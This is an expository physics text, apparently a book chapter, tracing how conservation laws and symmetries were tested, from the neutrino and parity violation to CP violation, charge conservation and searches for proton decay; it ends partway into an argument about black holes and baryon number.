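At the end of the 1920s, Bohr suggested that beta decay conserves energy only on average. Ellis and Wooster had mentioned this possibility before their heat measurement, but thought it best to ignore it for the time being. The idea became more attractive after the measurement, because the alternative was that energy was leaving a closed calorimeter undetected.

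Pauli (1930) chose that alternative. In *Pauli's letter of the 4th of December 1930*, he told a group of physicists that he had found a "desperate remedy" to save energy conservation. He suggested that the nucleus might emit a second particle along with the electron, with no electric charge and a mass no larger than roughly the electron's. Three bodies can share a fixed amount of energy in many ways, so the electrons can have a continuous range of energies even though every decay releases the same total. For radium E, that total is 1.05 MeV, the top of the range. On average, the electron takes 0.39 MeV and the unseen particle carries the other 0.66 MeV out through the walls of the calorimeter.

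Pauli's particle has to account for more than the missing energy, which makes it less suspicious than the undetectable radiation that was once supposed to explain the heat of radium. The momenta of the electron and the new nucleus don't balance either, and neither does their angular momentum. Every electron has a spin of one half in the usual quantum units. Radium E nuclei have a spin of 1 and polonium nuclei a spin of 0, and any motion of the particles around each other adds only whole numbers. An electron alone would leave half a unit unaccounted for, so Pauli's particle needs a half-integer spin. In every decay, it has to carry away the right amounts of energy, momentum and angular momentum.

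Pauli's and Bohr's proposals also predicted different energy losses for the nucleus. Under Bohr's proposal, the nucleus would lose the average energy of the electrons, so some electrons would come out with more energy than their nucleus lost. Pauli's proposal ruled this out, because the nucleus would always lose an amount equal to the highest electron energy.

Ellis and Nevill Mott found a way to compare these predictions in 1933. The nucleus then called thorium C can reach the same final state by emitting a beta particle and then an alpha particle, or an alpha and then a beta. Energy is a function of state, so both routes should release the same amount. They do if we count each beta decay at its highest electron energy and add the energy of any gamma rays that follow. In modern figures, the first route releases 2.25 MeV and then 8.95 MeV, and the second releases 6.21 MeV and then 5.00 MeV,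 so each totals about 11.2 MeV. The totals don't match if we use average electron energies instead.

Enrico Fermi turned Pauli's suggestion into a full theory in 1934. Chadwick had meanwhile used Pauli's original name, neutron, for a much heavier particle, so Fermi called this one the neutrino. Symmetry's *neutrino invention* (2007) translates the name as "little neutral one". Fermi's theory predicts how many electrons should have each energy. For the simplest decays, ignoring the electric pull of the nucleus and the tiny mass of the neutrino, the number with kinetic energy $T$ is proportional to

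$$p\,(T+mc^2)\,(Q-T)^2$$

where $p$ is the electron's momentum and $Q$ is the energy released. The factors before the last count the states of motion open to the electron, and the last counts those open to the neutrino. The curve falls smoothly to zero at $Q$, where the electron has taken everything. A bare claim that energy balances on average doesn't give this shape, or any other.

Physicists could also use Fermi's theory to calculate how rarely a neutrino interacts with matter. *The Physics of Neutrinos* (2013) reports that stopping a 1 MeV neutrino would take 50 light-years of water. The rarity of these interactions explained why the calorimeters had missed neutrinos, but it also made it seem that nobody would ever detect one.

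### Shankland's missing coincidences

While the neutrino was still hypothetical, the American physicist Robert Shankland reopened the question of light scattering by repeating the 1925 search for pairs of photons and recoil electrons. He used gamma rays, which have more energy than the X-rays used in 1925, and scattered them from air, aluminium, beryllium, paper and paraffin. He set his counters both at angles where Compton's theory predicted coincidences and at angles where it didn't. At the predicted angles he found fewer coincidences than expected, and chance could account for all of those he found.

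Science News published *Atomic Physics Must Discard Conservation of Energy Law* in March 1936. Dirac had already sided with Shankland in *Nature*, proposing a return to something like the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater for processes involving light or very fast particles. This would mean abandoning the existing quantum theory of light, but Dirac thought few physicists would regret that because the theory was complicated and full of difficulties. He also noted that physicists had introduced the neutrino, which nobody had observed, to preserve energy conservation.

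Others were more cautious. Peierls (1936), in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, agreed that the result contradicted conservation in each collision, but only if the evidence was sound and no energy or momentum was leaving in some unrecognised way. There was also reason for caution because Shankland had failed to find coincidences, which can easily happen when a counter misses most of the photons. Such a counter could not have produced Bothe and Geiger's result, since they had found coincidences where the rival theory predicted almost none.

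The Spectator (1936) reported in October that teams of English, Danish and German physicists, Bothe among them, had repeated the experiment and all disagreed with Shankland. A further test, *A repetition of the Bothe-Geiger experiment* (1936), went back to X-rays with electrical counting and again found coincidences. Bohr, who had once wanted to give up energy conservation for the same process, accepted the new results and wrote that the success of Fermi's theory had largely removed his doubts about beta decay. By 1950 faster counters had shown that the electron and the photon appear within about 15 billionths of a second of each other, a window more than 60,000 times narrower than the one Bothe and Geiger had used.

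### The neutrino detected

Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan finally detected the neutrino in 1956, next to a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. If a neutrino travels an estimated 50 light-years through water before interacting, a metre of water stops only about one in $5\times10^{17}$. But some ten trillion neutrinos from the reactor passed through each square centimetre of their detector every second, so a few would interact. The detector contained tanks of water with dissolved cadmium. When a neutrino (strictly an antineutrino) hits a proton in the water, it produces a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron. The positron at once annihilates with an electron, producing a flash of gamma rays. A few microseconds later, a cadmium nucleus captures the neutron and gives off a second flash.

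Like Bothe and Geiger, they looked for pairs of related signals, but this time the signals were separated by a short delay. They found about three more pairs an hour with the reactor running than with it shut down. CERN's *December 1930* recalls that Pauli, who had waited almost 26 years, wrote back, "Everything comes to him who knows how to wait."

Reines and Cowan gave Pauli's particle the independent evidence it had lacked by detecting its effects where it was absorbed, rather than inferring it from the energy missing where it was emitted. Their result also means that a sealed box can lose energy through its walls while every instrument inside works perfectly. A calorimeter around radium E still registers only about a third of the energy released. Conservation gives a reliable upper limit on the heat in such a box, but a shortfall doesn't show that energy has vanished.

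## Parity and CP: symmetries that failed in the weak force

Physicists trusted mirror symmetry about as much as energy conservation, but only energy conservation held up when tested in beta decay. A law has mirror symmetry, or conserves parity, if the mirror image of every process it allows is also possible and equally likely. Gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force that holds nuclei together all appear to have this symmetry. In 1957 experiments showed that the weak force, which causes beta decay, lacks it. Physicists then relied on a weaker symmetry, called CP, until it too was found to fail in 1964.

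### Why physicists trusted the mirror

Forman (1982), in *Parity*, explains parity symmetry by imagining a message to a distant galaxy. A being there can hear us but can't see us or receive objects from us, and we want to tell it which way to turn at the order "Right face!" We would have to describe an experiment whose outcome distinguishes left from right, and physicists knew of none. Human hearts are on the left, and many molecules in living things have a definite handedness, but nobody thought the laws of nature required this. Shortly before the decisive result, Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe "that the Lord is a weak left-hander" (APS, *October 1956*, 2022).

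In quantum mechanics, many states have a definite parity, which is even if the wave function keeps its sign when all three space coordinates reverse and odd if the sign changes. A force with mirror symmetry never turns an even state into an odd one. This rule worked well for atoms and nuclei, but by 1955 it had led to a puzzle. Two particles, then called theta and tau, had almost the same mass and lifetime. The theta decayed into two pions, which form an even state, and the tau into three, which form an odd one. If parity was conserved, the theta and tau had to be different particles.

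### A symmetry nobody had tested

Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, considered the alternative that theta and tau are the same particle and that the weak force, which makes it decay, doesn't conserve parity. They reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that parity conservation in weak decays was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

The most precise tests of mirror symmetry were not sensitive enough to detect a violation by the weak force. A force that breaks this symmetry mixes a little of the opposite parity into every atomic and nuclear state. Measurements on the neutron had shown that this admixture was at most 3 parts in $10^{13}$, but the weak force is so feeble that even a large violation would produce only about 1 part in $10^{24}$.

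The many experiments on beta decay had a different defect. Let $C$ stand for the strength of the interactions that conserve parity and $C'$ for the strength of those that don't. Experimenters had measured the energies of the particles and the angles between their paths, which are the same in a mirror. The predictions for such quantities depend on $|C|^2+|C'|^2$, so decades of results fitted equally well whether $C'$ was zero or not, and did not test mirror symmetry. To detect $C'$, an experimenter had to measure a quantity that changes sign in a mirror, whose predicted value includes a term containing the product $CC'$.

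### The cobalt experiment

Lee and Yang suggested lining up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and checking whether the electrons from their decay come out more often in one direction along the spin axis. Wu, Ambler and colleagues did the experiment and reported it in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (1957).

Heat would knock the spins out of line, so the nuclei had to be about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. The team grew a layer of crystal containing cobalt-60, about 0.05 millimetres thick, on a salt that they could cool magnetically. A coil around the sample then produced a vertical magnetic field that lined up the spins. A small anthracene crystal two centimetres above the cobalt flashed whenever an electron hit it, and a four-foot light pipe carried the flashes to a detector at the top of the apparatus.

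The team counted electrons with the field pointing up and with it pointing down. These two arrangements are mirror images. A mirror on the wall beside the apparatus reverses the current in the coil and the spin of the nuclei, but leaves the counter above them. Mirror symmetry therefore requires equal counts.

The counter registered many more electrons when the spins pointed down. (By convention, a spin points the way a right-handed screw would advance if it turned with the nucleus.) The number of electrons at an angle $\theta$ from the spin follows

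$$I(\theta) \propto 1+\alpha\cos\theta$$

and Wu and colleagues found $\alpha$ to be about −0.4, after correcting for electrons that bounced back from the sample. This means that about 60 percent of the electrons left on the side opposite to the spin and 40 percent on the other. The nuclei were only about 60 percent aligned, so with perfect alignment the coefficient would have been about −0.7 or stronger.

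The team checked whether the magnetic field was steering electrons into the counter. They used gamma rays from the same nuclei to measure how well the spins were aligned. As the sample warmed over about six minutes, the alignment and the difference in electron counts disappeared together, although the field stayed on. Cobalt on a plastic disc in the same housing was too warm to align, and it showed no large asymmetry. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich soon found a similar asymmetry in the decay of muons, heavier relatives of the electron.

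Lee and Yang had already described a way that mirror symmetry could still hold. Every known kind of particle might have a partner of opposite handedness that happens to be rare in our part of the universe. The laws would then be symmetric, and only our surroundings would be asymmetric. Nobody has found such partners, and physicists accepted that the weak force distinguishes left from right.

### The retreat to CP and its failure

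The cobalt result also implied that the weak force violates another symmetry, called C, which exchanges particles with their antiparticles. But the two violations seemed to cancel. Anti-cobalt should emit its positrons mostly along the spin, just as ordinary cobalt appears to emit its electrons when seen in a mirror. Physicists therefore proposed that the laws stay the same under CP, which combines reflecting a process with exchanging particles and antiparticles. If CP held, the being in the distant galaxy would be unsure again, because the cobalt experiment gives the opposite answer if the being and its cobalt are made of antimatter.

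In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay found that CP fails too. Cronin (1993), in *The Experimental Discovery of CP Violation*, calls the result "a complete surprise" and says the possibility of a violation had not motivated the experiment.

They studied neutral kaons, the uncharged form of the particle once called theta or tau. A neutral kaon and its antiparticle can turn into each other, so the states with definite lifetimes are mixtures of the two. If CP holds, one mixture is even under CP and decays quickly into two pions. The other is odd, can't decay into two pions, and lives several hundred times longer. Far enough from the source, a beam contains only the long-lived kind and should never produce a pair of pions by itself. By 1961, according to Cronin, experiments had shown that at most 0.3 percent of long-lived kaons decay into two particles.

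Christenson and his colleagues found 45 ± 9 decays into two pions among 22,700, a rate of 2.0 ± 0.4 per thousand. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that, as their main check, they put two inches of tungsten into the beam to regenerate short-lived kaons and recorded the well-known two-pion decays of those particles. The unexpected events matched these decays in mass and in the spread of their angles. *Tests of Discrete Space-Time Symmetries* (Takahashi, 2026) gives the modern rate as 1.967 ± 0.010 per thousand. The experiment that set the 1961 limit was not quite sensitive enough to detect the effect.

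According to the CERN Courier, the announcement at a conference in Dubna met with scepticism and many questions. Some theorists suggested that CP still held and that an unknown long-range field from surrounding matter was acting differently on kaons and antikaons. The result would then be due to outside interference, like an exception to a hedged law. But the simplest version of this idea implied that the rate should grow with the square of the kaon's energy, and experiments at several times the energy found about the same rate.

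Long-lived kaons also produce slightly more positrons than electrons when they decay, by about 0.33 percent of the total. We could therefore tell the distant being which charge we call positive, and then use cobalt to explain left and right.

### CP violation in baryons

Physicists later found CP violation in other mesons, which consist of a quark and an antiquark. *Observation of charge-parity symmetry breaking in baryon decays* (LHCb collaboration, 2025) reported the first CP violation seen in baryons, the three-quark particles that include protons and neutrons. The team studied a heavy relative of the proton that decays into a proton, a kaon and two pions. They counted about 41,840 of these decays and 38,850 of the matching antiparticle decays, a difference of 3.71 percent of the total.

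Part of that difference would exist even without CP violation, because colliding protons produce slightly more of the baryon than of its antiparticle and a detector made of matter responds differently to each. To measure these effects, the team used a similar decay in which theory predicts no CP violation and found a difference of 1.25 percent. After subtracting this and a tiny further correction, they found an asymmetry of 2.45 percent, 5.2 standard deviations from zero.

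Earlier searches in baryons had found no clear violation, although the same quark processes occur in them as in mesons. The formula for the asymmetry shows how that can happen. The baryon can decay by two routes that interfere like waves, and the asymmetry is

$$A_{CP} = \frac{2\sin\Delta\delta\,\sin\Delta\phi}{r + 1/r + 2\cos\Delta\delta\,\cos\Delta\phi}$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two amplitudes, $\Delta\phi$ is a phase difference from the weak force, which changes sign for antiparticles, and $\Delta\delta$ is one from the strong force, which doesn't. If $\Delta\delta$ is zero, the asymmetry is zero however badly the weak force violates CP. As with the early beta-decay data, agreement with a symmetry is only evidence for it if the experiment could have revealed a violation.

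Whether the weak force violates CP also depends on how many families of quarks exist. There are three, which differ mainly in mass. *Tests of Conservation Laws* (Pich and Ramsey-Musolf, 2024) notes that CP would be exact with only one or two. The physicists of 1964 knew particles from only two families, so the CP violation they saw in kaons was an effect of quarks that nobody had discovered. The theory of the strong force also allows a term that violates CP, but measurements on the neutron limit the size of that term to about 2 parts in ten billion, and nobody knows why it is so small.

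### The CPT theorem

If CP is combined with time reversal, or T, the result is CPT, which reflects space, exchanges particles with antiparticles and reverses the direction of time. *CERN AD/ELENA Antimatter Program* (2025) describes it as the only combination of C, P and T that still appears to be exact. Unlike parity or CP, it follows from a theorem, which holds for any quantum field theory that meets these conditions:

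- The laws are the same in every place, at every time, in every orientation and for every steadily moving observer. The last two parts together are Lorentz symmetry.
- The theory is local, so measurements at two places that light can't connect in time don't influence each other.
- Energy has a lowest value.
- Each field has a finite number of components.

Greaves and Thomas (2012), in *The CPT theorem*, prove a version with somewhat different conditions and know of no way to weaken them substantially.

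A short calculation shows where the theorem comes from. For an observer moving along the $x$ axis, relativity mixes position and time. In units where the speed of light is 1,

$$x' = x\cosh\eta + t\sinh\eta, \qquad t' = t\cosh\eta + x\sinh\eta$$

where the number $\eta$ depends on the observer's velocity. No real value of $\eta$ reverses time. But the imaginary value $\eta = i\pi$ makes $\cosh\eta$ equal to −1 and $\sinh\eta$ equal to 0, so that $x'=-x$ and $t'=-t$. A half turn about the $x$ axis then reverses the other two directions of space. So the complete reflection of space and time lies at the end of a continuous path of Lorentz transformations, provided the path may pass through complex numbers. Res Jost used this fact in a general proof in 1957, according to *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*. The condition on energy lets the equations be extended along the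 path, and at its end particles have become antiparticles. No such path leads to P alone or to T alone, so Lorentz symmetry doesn't protect either of them.

The theorem implies that a particle and its antiparticle have exactly the same mass. The tightest test again uses neutral kaons. According to Takahashi, their mass differs from that of their antiparticles by less than 6 parts in $10^{19}$, assuming that CPT fails in no other way. The test is so sensitive because the long-lived and short-lived kaons differ in mass by only about $3.5\times10^{-12}$ million electronvolts, which *CP violation studies at Super Tau-Charm Facility* (2025) puts 14 orders of magnitude below the kaon's own mass. Even a tiny mass difference between kaon and antikaon would therefore noticeably disturb how they mix.

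The CPT theorem guarantees CPT symmetry only if its premises hold. *Quantum gravity phenomenology at the dawn of the multi-messenger era* (2021) notes that the standard proof assumes flat spacetime and that many physicists expect quantum gravity to cause small violations. Some nonlocal theories also violate CPT while keeping Lorentz symmetry. They seem to contradict O. W. Greenberg's theorem that CPT violation implies Lorentz violation. In *Remarks on a challenge to the relation between CPT and Lorentz violation* (2011), Greenberg answers that his theorem assumes locality, so it doesn't apply to them.

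### Three forces and a fourth

Mirror symmetry was a by-product of the particular forces that physicists had tested, though it looked like a meta-law, a law that other laws must obey. It was still reasonable to trust it. By the same calculation as for energy conservation, someone who began with even odds that the symmetry was a meta-law and found it in three forces should have been 94 percent confident that a fourth had it too. Physicists made a worse mistake when they assumed that they had already tested the weak force.

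Continuous symmetries, such as those under shifts in time and rotations, are better supported, mainly because physicists have tested their consequences in the weak force too. In 1956, Lee and Yang found that weak decays gave evidence for the conservation of energy, momentum and electric charge, but not of angular momentum, so rotation symmetry had the same gap in its evidence as parity. Rotation symmetry has since passed this test, because the modern theory of the weak force assumes it and correctly predicts the directions of decay products.

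A second advantage of continuous symmetries is that some of them imply others. Combining changes of velocity in two different directions produces a rotation, so a force that is symmetric under all changes of velocity must also be symmetric under rotations. Similarly, if energy is conserved for every steadily moving observer, momentum must be conserved too. A test of one of these principles is therefore partly a test of the others. Tests of rotation symmetry, however, provided no evidence about mirror symmetry, which physicists could give up while keeping symmetry under rotations and changes of velocity.

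This mutual support doesn't show that the whole set is exact. CP fails in kaon decay by only two parts in a thousand, and a continuous symmetry could fail by an amount too small for present experiments to detect. Pich and Ramsey-Musolf report that searches for violations of Lorentz symmetry have found none so far. Applying even energy conservation to an undiscovered force is an extrapolation, as applying parity to the weak force was before 1957, though energy conservation has more evidence behind it.

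## Electric charge and baryon number: exact and accidental conservation

Nobody has ever seen total electric charge or baryon number change. Baryon number counts +1 for each proton and neutron, −1 for each of their antiparticles, and 0 for electrons and light. Experiments have set a far higher lower limit on the lifetime of the proton than on that of the electron, so by this measure the evidence for baryon number conservation is stronger. Yet most particle physicists expect charge to be conserved exactly and baryon number not to be. They base this on the theory behind each law, which also limits how an undiscovered force could affect it.

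### Charge and the consistency of electromagnetism

Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields, leave no room for charge to appear or vanish. One of them relates the magnetic field $\mathbf{B}$ to the current $\mathbf{j}$ and the changing electric field $\mathbf{E}$:

$$\nabla\times\mathbf{B} = \mu_0\,\mathbf{j} + \mu_0\varepsilon_0\,\frac{\partial\mathbf{E}}{\partial t}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The left side is a curl, and a curl never has a net outflow from any point. The right side can't have one either, so

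$$\nabla\cdot\mathbf{j} + \varepsilon_0\,\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\left(\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E}\right) = 0$$

Another of Maxwell's equations, Gauss's law, makes $\varepsilon_0\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E}$ equal to the charge density $\rho$. Putting that in gives the continuity equation with no source term:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{j} = 0$$

If a charge vanished on the spot, the equations would have no solution.

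Gauss's law also makes charge measurable from a distance. An experimenter can calculate the total charge inside a sphere by measuring the electric field over its entire surface.

In quantum mechanics, charge conservation comes from a symmetry. The wave function $\psi$ of a particle has a phase, an angle that no experiment can measure by itself. Suppose we turn the phase of every particle in proportion to its charge $q$:

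$$\psi \to e^{iq\theta}\,\psi$$

If the angle $\theta$ is the same everywhere and at all times, nothing observable changes. This is a global symmetry, and Noether's first theorem derives the conservation of charge from it. ("Global" describes the transformation here. The conservation law that follows is still local.)

A gauge symmetry is a stricter requirement, because $\theta$ can vary with place and time. Matter alone lacks this symmetry, since a difference in phase between neighbouring points affects how a particle moves. The electromagnetic field restores it, because a matching change in the field's potentials cancels the effect of the varying phase. In the standard theory, this works only if the field interacts with a conserved charge and the field's particle, the photon, has no mass. If the photon had a mass, Maxwell's equations would gain an extra term, and the calculation above would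 no longer show that the source of charge must be zero.

Physicists generally treat the extremely low limits on the photon's mass as evidence that charge conservation is exact, according to *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* (2022). Some speculative theories still allow violations by breaking the gauge symmetry or letting charge leak into extra dimensions of space.

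Adding a charge-creating force to the known forces would make the equations of electromagnetism inconsistent. This makes charge conservation a better candidate for a constraint than energy conservation, whose derivation from time-shift symmetry needed a further assumption about potentials. The argument for charge conservation still has an empirical premise, that the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism is exact.

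### The search for electron decay

The electron is the lightest charged particle, so it can decay only if charge conservation fails. It might then turn into a neutrino and a photon, each with half the electron's rest energy, or about 256,000 electronvolts. Agostini, Appel and colleagues (2015), in *A test of electric charge conservation with Borexino*, looked for photons of this energy in a tank of liquid scintillator deep under an Italian mountain. The scintillator glows when a particle deposits energy in it. They found no sign of the decay and concluded, at 90 percent confidence, that the electron's mean lifetime for this decay is at least $6.6\times10^{28}$ years, about 100 times the previous limit.

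Because decay is random, an experiment can test such a lifetime without running that long. With a mean lifetime of $10^{28}$ years, about one electron in $10^{28}$ decays each year, and a large detector contains far more electrons than that. At the Borexino limit, a human body would lose at most about one electron every three years through this decay.

An electron decaying into three neutrinos would produce no flash, but it would leave a hole in its atom. The Majorana Demonstrator, an array of germanium detectors in South Dakota, looked for the 11,100 electronvolts that a germanium atom releases when it refills a hole in its innermost shell. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* reports a lower limit of $3.2\times10^{25}$ years on the electron's lifetime from this search. The limit is 2,000 times weaker than Borexino's, but it covers a decay with no visible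 products.

### The few terms that the Standard Model allows

Baryon number has no counterpart to the electromagnetic field. The protons and neutrons in a closed box can be detected from outside only through their mass and charge, and no known equation becomes inconsistent if one of them vanishes. Physicists explain the conservation of baryon number by the scarcity of processes that could change it.

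The Standard Model describes all known particles and every known force except gravity. Most physicists regard it as an effective theory, accurate up to some energy, with small corrections from physics beyond it. They sort the terms of its Lagrangian by dimension. Each field for a quark or a lepton (the electron, muon, tau and three kinds of neutrino) adds 3/2 to a term's dimension. Each derivative or force field adds 1, as does the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass.

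Every complete term has to come to 4. If a product of fields has a higher dimension $d$, it needs a factor of $1/M^{d-4}$, where $M$ is the mass of the undiscovered particles responsible for it. In a process at energy $E$, its effect is smaller than that of the leading terms by a factor of about $(E/M)^{d-4}$. Only a few kinds of term have dimension 4 or less:

- the motion of each quark and lepton, including its interactions with the electromagnetic, weak and strong fields
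- the energy of those three fields
- the motion of the Higgs field and its interactions with itself and the weak and electromagnetic fields
- the interaction of the Higgs field with a quark and an antiquark, or with a lepton and an antilepton

Every quark field in these terms comes with an antiquark field, so shifting the phase of all quark fields by the same angle leaves the terms unchanged. By Noether's theorem, the number of quarks minus the number of antiquarks stays constant, and baryon number is a third of this difference. The same argument applies to each family of leptons, so electron number, muon number and tau number are separately conserved.

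These symmetries are accidental, meaning that they follow from the few terms an effective theory allows at leading order rather than being imposed. A term that breaks baryon number must contain at least three quarks, because fewer quarks cannot cancel their strong-force charges without an antiquark. Three quark fields have mass dimension 4½, which already exceeds the leading-order limit of 4. Relativity also requires an even number of fermion fields, so the simplest such term includes a lepton and has dimension 6. *2004 TASI Lectures on Supersymmetry Breaking* points out that the proton is therefore "automatically long-lived" if $M$ is large, even if the fundamental theory has no baryon symmetry.

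Physicists have already seen an accidental symmetry fail in this way. *Lectures on Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2015) gives the example of mirror symmetry in electromagnetism. The leading terms for electrons and light preserve this symmetry, but terms of dimension six can break it, and the weak force produces such terms at low energies.

### Neutrinos and the lepton families

There is only one kind of term with dimension five. It contains two leptons and two Higgs fields, and it breaks lepton number. *Memories of Steven Weinberg (1933-2021)* (2022) recalls that Weinberg, who described this term in 1979, said that year at the Harvard faculty club that he had become convinced that neutrinos have mass. The term gives them a mass of about

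$$m_\nu \approx \frac{v^2}{M}$$

where $v$ is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space, 174 billion electronvolts (GeV). A neutrino mass of 0.05 electronvolts implies that $M$ is about $6\times10^{14}$ GeV, if the term has no other small factor in it. The largest accelerator reaches about $10^4$ GeV.

If neutrinos have different masses, they can change family as they travel. The probability that an electron antineutrino of energy $E$ has changed after a distance $L$ is roughly

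$$P \approx \sin^2 2\theta_{12}\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\Delta m^2_{21}\,L}{4E}\right)$$

where $\theta_{12}$ measures how strongly the families mix and $\Delta m^2_{21}$ is the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses. The best values come from JUNO, a detector in southern China about 53 kilometres from two groups of nuclear reactors. *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (2025) reports that 59.1 days of data gave $\sin^2\theta_{12} = 0.3092 \pm 0.0087$ and $\Delta m^2_{21} = (7.50 \pm 0.12)\times10^{-5}$ square electronvolts. This was 1.6 times as precise as all earlier measurements combined. With these values, about 85 percent of antineutrinos with an energy near 3 MeV have changed family by the time they reach JUNO.

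The separate conservation laws for the lepton families are therefore false. They also forbid a muon from decaying into an electron and a photon, and for that process they remain almost exact. Neutrino masses alone would allow fewer than one muon in $10^{50}$ to decay this way. A broken conservation law can thus be far more reliable for some processes than for others.

Total lepton number may still be exactly conserved, because oscillations only move a unit from one family to another. Neutrinos might get their masses from undiscovered partners through ordinary dimension-four terms, which can conserve lepton number. In that case, the dimension-five term need not exist.

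### A violation within the Standard Model

Even the leading terms do not conserve baryon number exactly. *Beyond the Standard Model* (2012) guarantees a stable proton only at the perturbative level, meaning in calculations that add up the effects of the forces order by order. These calculations miss a process that Gerard 't Hooft described in 1976. The weak field has many lowest-energy states separated by barriers, and it can tunnel from one to the next. Each transition changes both baryon number and lepton number by three, one for each family, and leaves their difference unchanged.

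The probability of tunnelling contains the factor

$$e^{-4\pi/\alpha_w} \approx 10^{-160}$$

where $\alpha_w$, about 0.034, measures the strength of the weak force. With a factor this small, it has probably never happened in the observable universe since the universe cooled. It couldn't destroy a single proton anyway, because baryon number has to change by three. But above about $10^{15}$ kelvin, the field has enough energy to cross the barriers without tunnelling. In the first moments of the universe, baryon number would have changed frequently.

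### How long a proton should last

Terms of dimension six would break baryon number much more often. The usual estimate of the resulting proton lifetime takes only a few steps. The term has a factor of $1/M^2$, and the decay rate depends on its square, $1/M^4$. In the units of particle physics, a rate has the dimension of a mass, so the formula needs five powers of some other mass. The only natural candidate is the mass of the proton, $m_p$. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018) adds a factor of $1/16\pi$ for the ways in which the decay products can share the energy. The lifetime is the inverse of the rate:

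$$\tau \approx \frac{16\pi M^4}{m_p^5}$$

Take $M$ to be $10^{15}$ GeV. The proton's mass is 0.938 GeV, and its fifth power is 0.726, so

$$\tau \approx \frac{50.3\times10^{60}}{0.726}\ \text{GeV}^{-1} \approx 6.9\times10^{61}\ \text{GeV}^{-1}$$

One inverse GeV corresponds to $6.6\times10^{-25}$ seconds, so the estimated proton lifetime is about $4.6\times10^{37}$ seconds, or $1.4\times10^{30}$ years. This is $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. The estimate ignores the strength of the new force and the structure of the proton, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

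Because the lifetime grows as the fourth power of $M$, making $M$ ten times as large makes the proton last 10,000 times as long. The dimension of the term matters even more. If a dimension-five term could break baryon number, the formula would be $16\pi M^2/m_p^3$, and a proton would last about 15 months with $M$ at $10^{15}$ GeV.

Baryon conservation is a coincidence in the sense used in discussing energy conservation, because a new kind of force could easily break it. But it is an unusual one, because theory limits how much a force carried by heavy particles can break it.

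### Unified theories and the search for proton decay

Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as parts of a single force, which would appear at energies around $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ GeV. They group quarks with leptons, and the new heavy particles they predict can turn one into the other. The simplest such theory, minimal SU(5), was proposed in 1974 and predicts that protons decay mainly into a positron and a neutral pion, with a lifetime that experiments could test by the 1980s.

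The most sensitive search uses Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water under 1,000 metres of rock in Japan. A charged particle that travels faster than light does in water emits a cone of light, which more than 11,000 sensors on the walls record as a ring. The positron and the pion would move in opposite directions, and their energies would add up to the rest energy of a proton. The main background comes from neutrinos produced in the atmosphere, whose interactions only rarely match this pattern.

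*Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) reports no candidates for the positron decay in 450 kiloton-years of data, which puts the lifetime above $2.4\times10^{34}$ years at 90 percent confidence. We can roughly check this figure. A kiloton of water contains $3.3\times10^{32}$ protons, so the search covered $1.5\times10^{35}$ proton-years. If the lifetime were exactly $2.4\times10^{34}$ years, about six protons would have decayed. The detector identifies somewhat under 40 percent of such decays, so the search would have found 2.3 on average, with a 10 percent chance of finding none. By the estimate above, this limit means $M$ is at least about $10^{16}$ GeV.

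Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026) state in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* that results from Super-Kamiokande and earlier detectors rule out minimal SU(5) and its minimal supersymmetric version, in which every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. More elaborate unified theories predict proton lifetimes beyond the present limits, so the results do not rule out unification itself.

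Because theories disagree about how a proton would decay, the team has kept searching for other decays. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰*, followed up calculations suggesting that decays with two pions could be about as common as those with one. They found one candidate for each decay, as expected from atmospheric neutrinos. Jung, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Search for nucleon decay via p → νπ⁺ and n → νπ⁰*, looked for decays into a pion and an unseen neutrino. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported on decays into a positron or an antimuon and an invisible particle, which might be new and light, and so not covered by the argument from heavy masses.

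| Decay | Lifetime of at least (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proton to positron and neutral pion | $2.4\times10^{34}$ | *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* |
| Proton to positron and two neutral pions | $7.2\times10^{33}$ | Abe and colleagues |
| Proton to positron and massless invisible particle | $1.7\times10^{33}$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Neutron to neutrino and neutral pion | $1.4\times10^{33}$ | Jung and colleagues |
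| Proton to neutrino and charged pion | $3.5\times10^{32}$ | Jung and colleagues |

JUNO, which began taking physics data on 26 August 2025, can look for decays that are hard to detect in water. One produces a kaon that is too slow to emit a cone of light in water but does produce light in JUNO's 20,000 tonnes of scintillator. In another, a neutron inside a carbon nucleus decays into neutrinos, and the remaining nucleus can give off three signals close together. *Baryon Number Violation* (2025) projects that two years of data will improve the limits on such invisible decays about tenfold.

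Hyper-Kamiokande, the successor to Super-Kamiokande, is under construction. Kisiel (2026), in *Status of the Hyper-Kamiokande experiment*, gives its usable mass as 186,000 tonnes of water, about seven times that of Super-Kamiokande, and its planned start as 2028. It should eventually be sensitive to proton lifetimes of around $10^{35}$ years. But because the lifetime scales as $M^4$, a tenfold gain in lifetime raises the limit on $M$ by a factor of only 1.8.

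### Black holes and global symmetries

A different argument suggests that baryon number conservation can't be exact in any theory that includes gravity. If a star like the Sun, with about $10^{57}$ protons and neutrons, collapsed into a black hole, its mass, spin and electric charge would still be measurable from outside, but its baryon number would not, because baryon number has no long-range field. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes slowly radiate their mass away, and this radiation would not depend on the star's baryon number.

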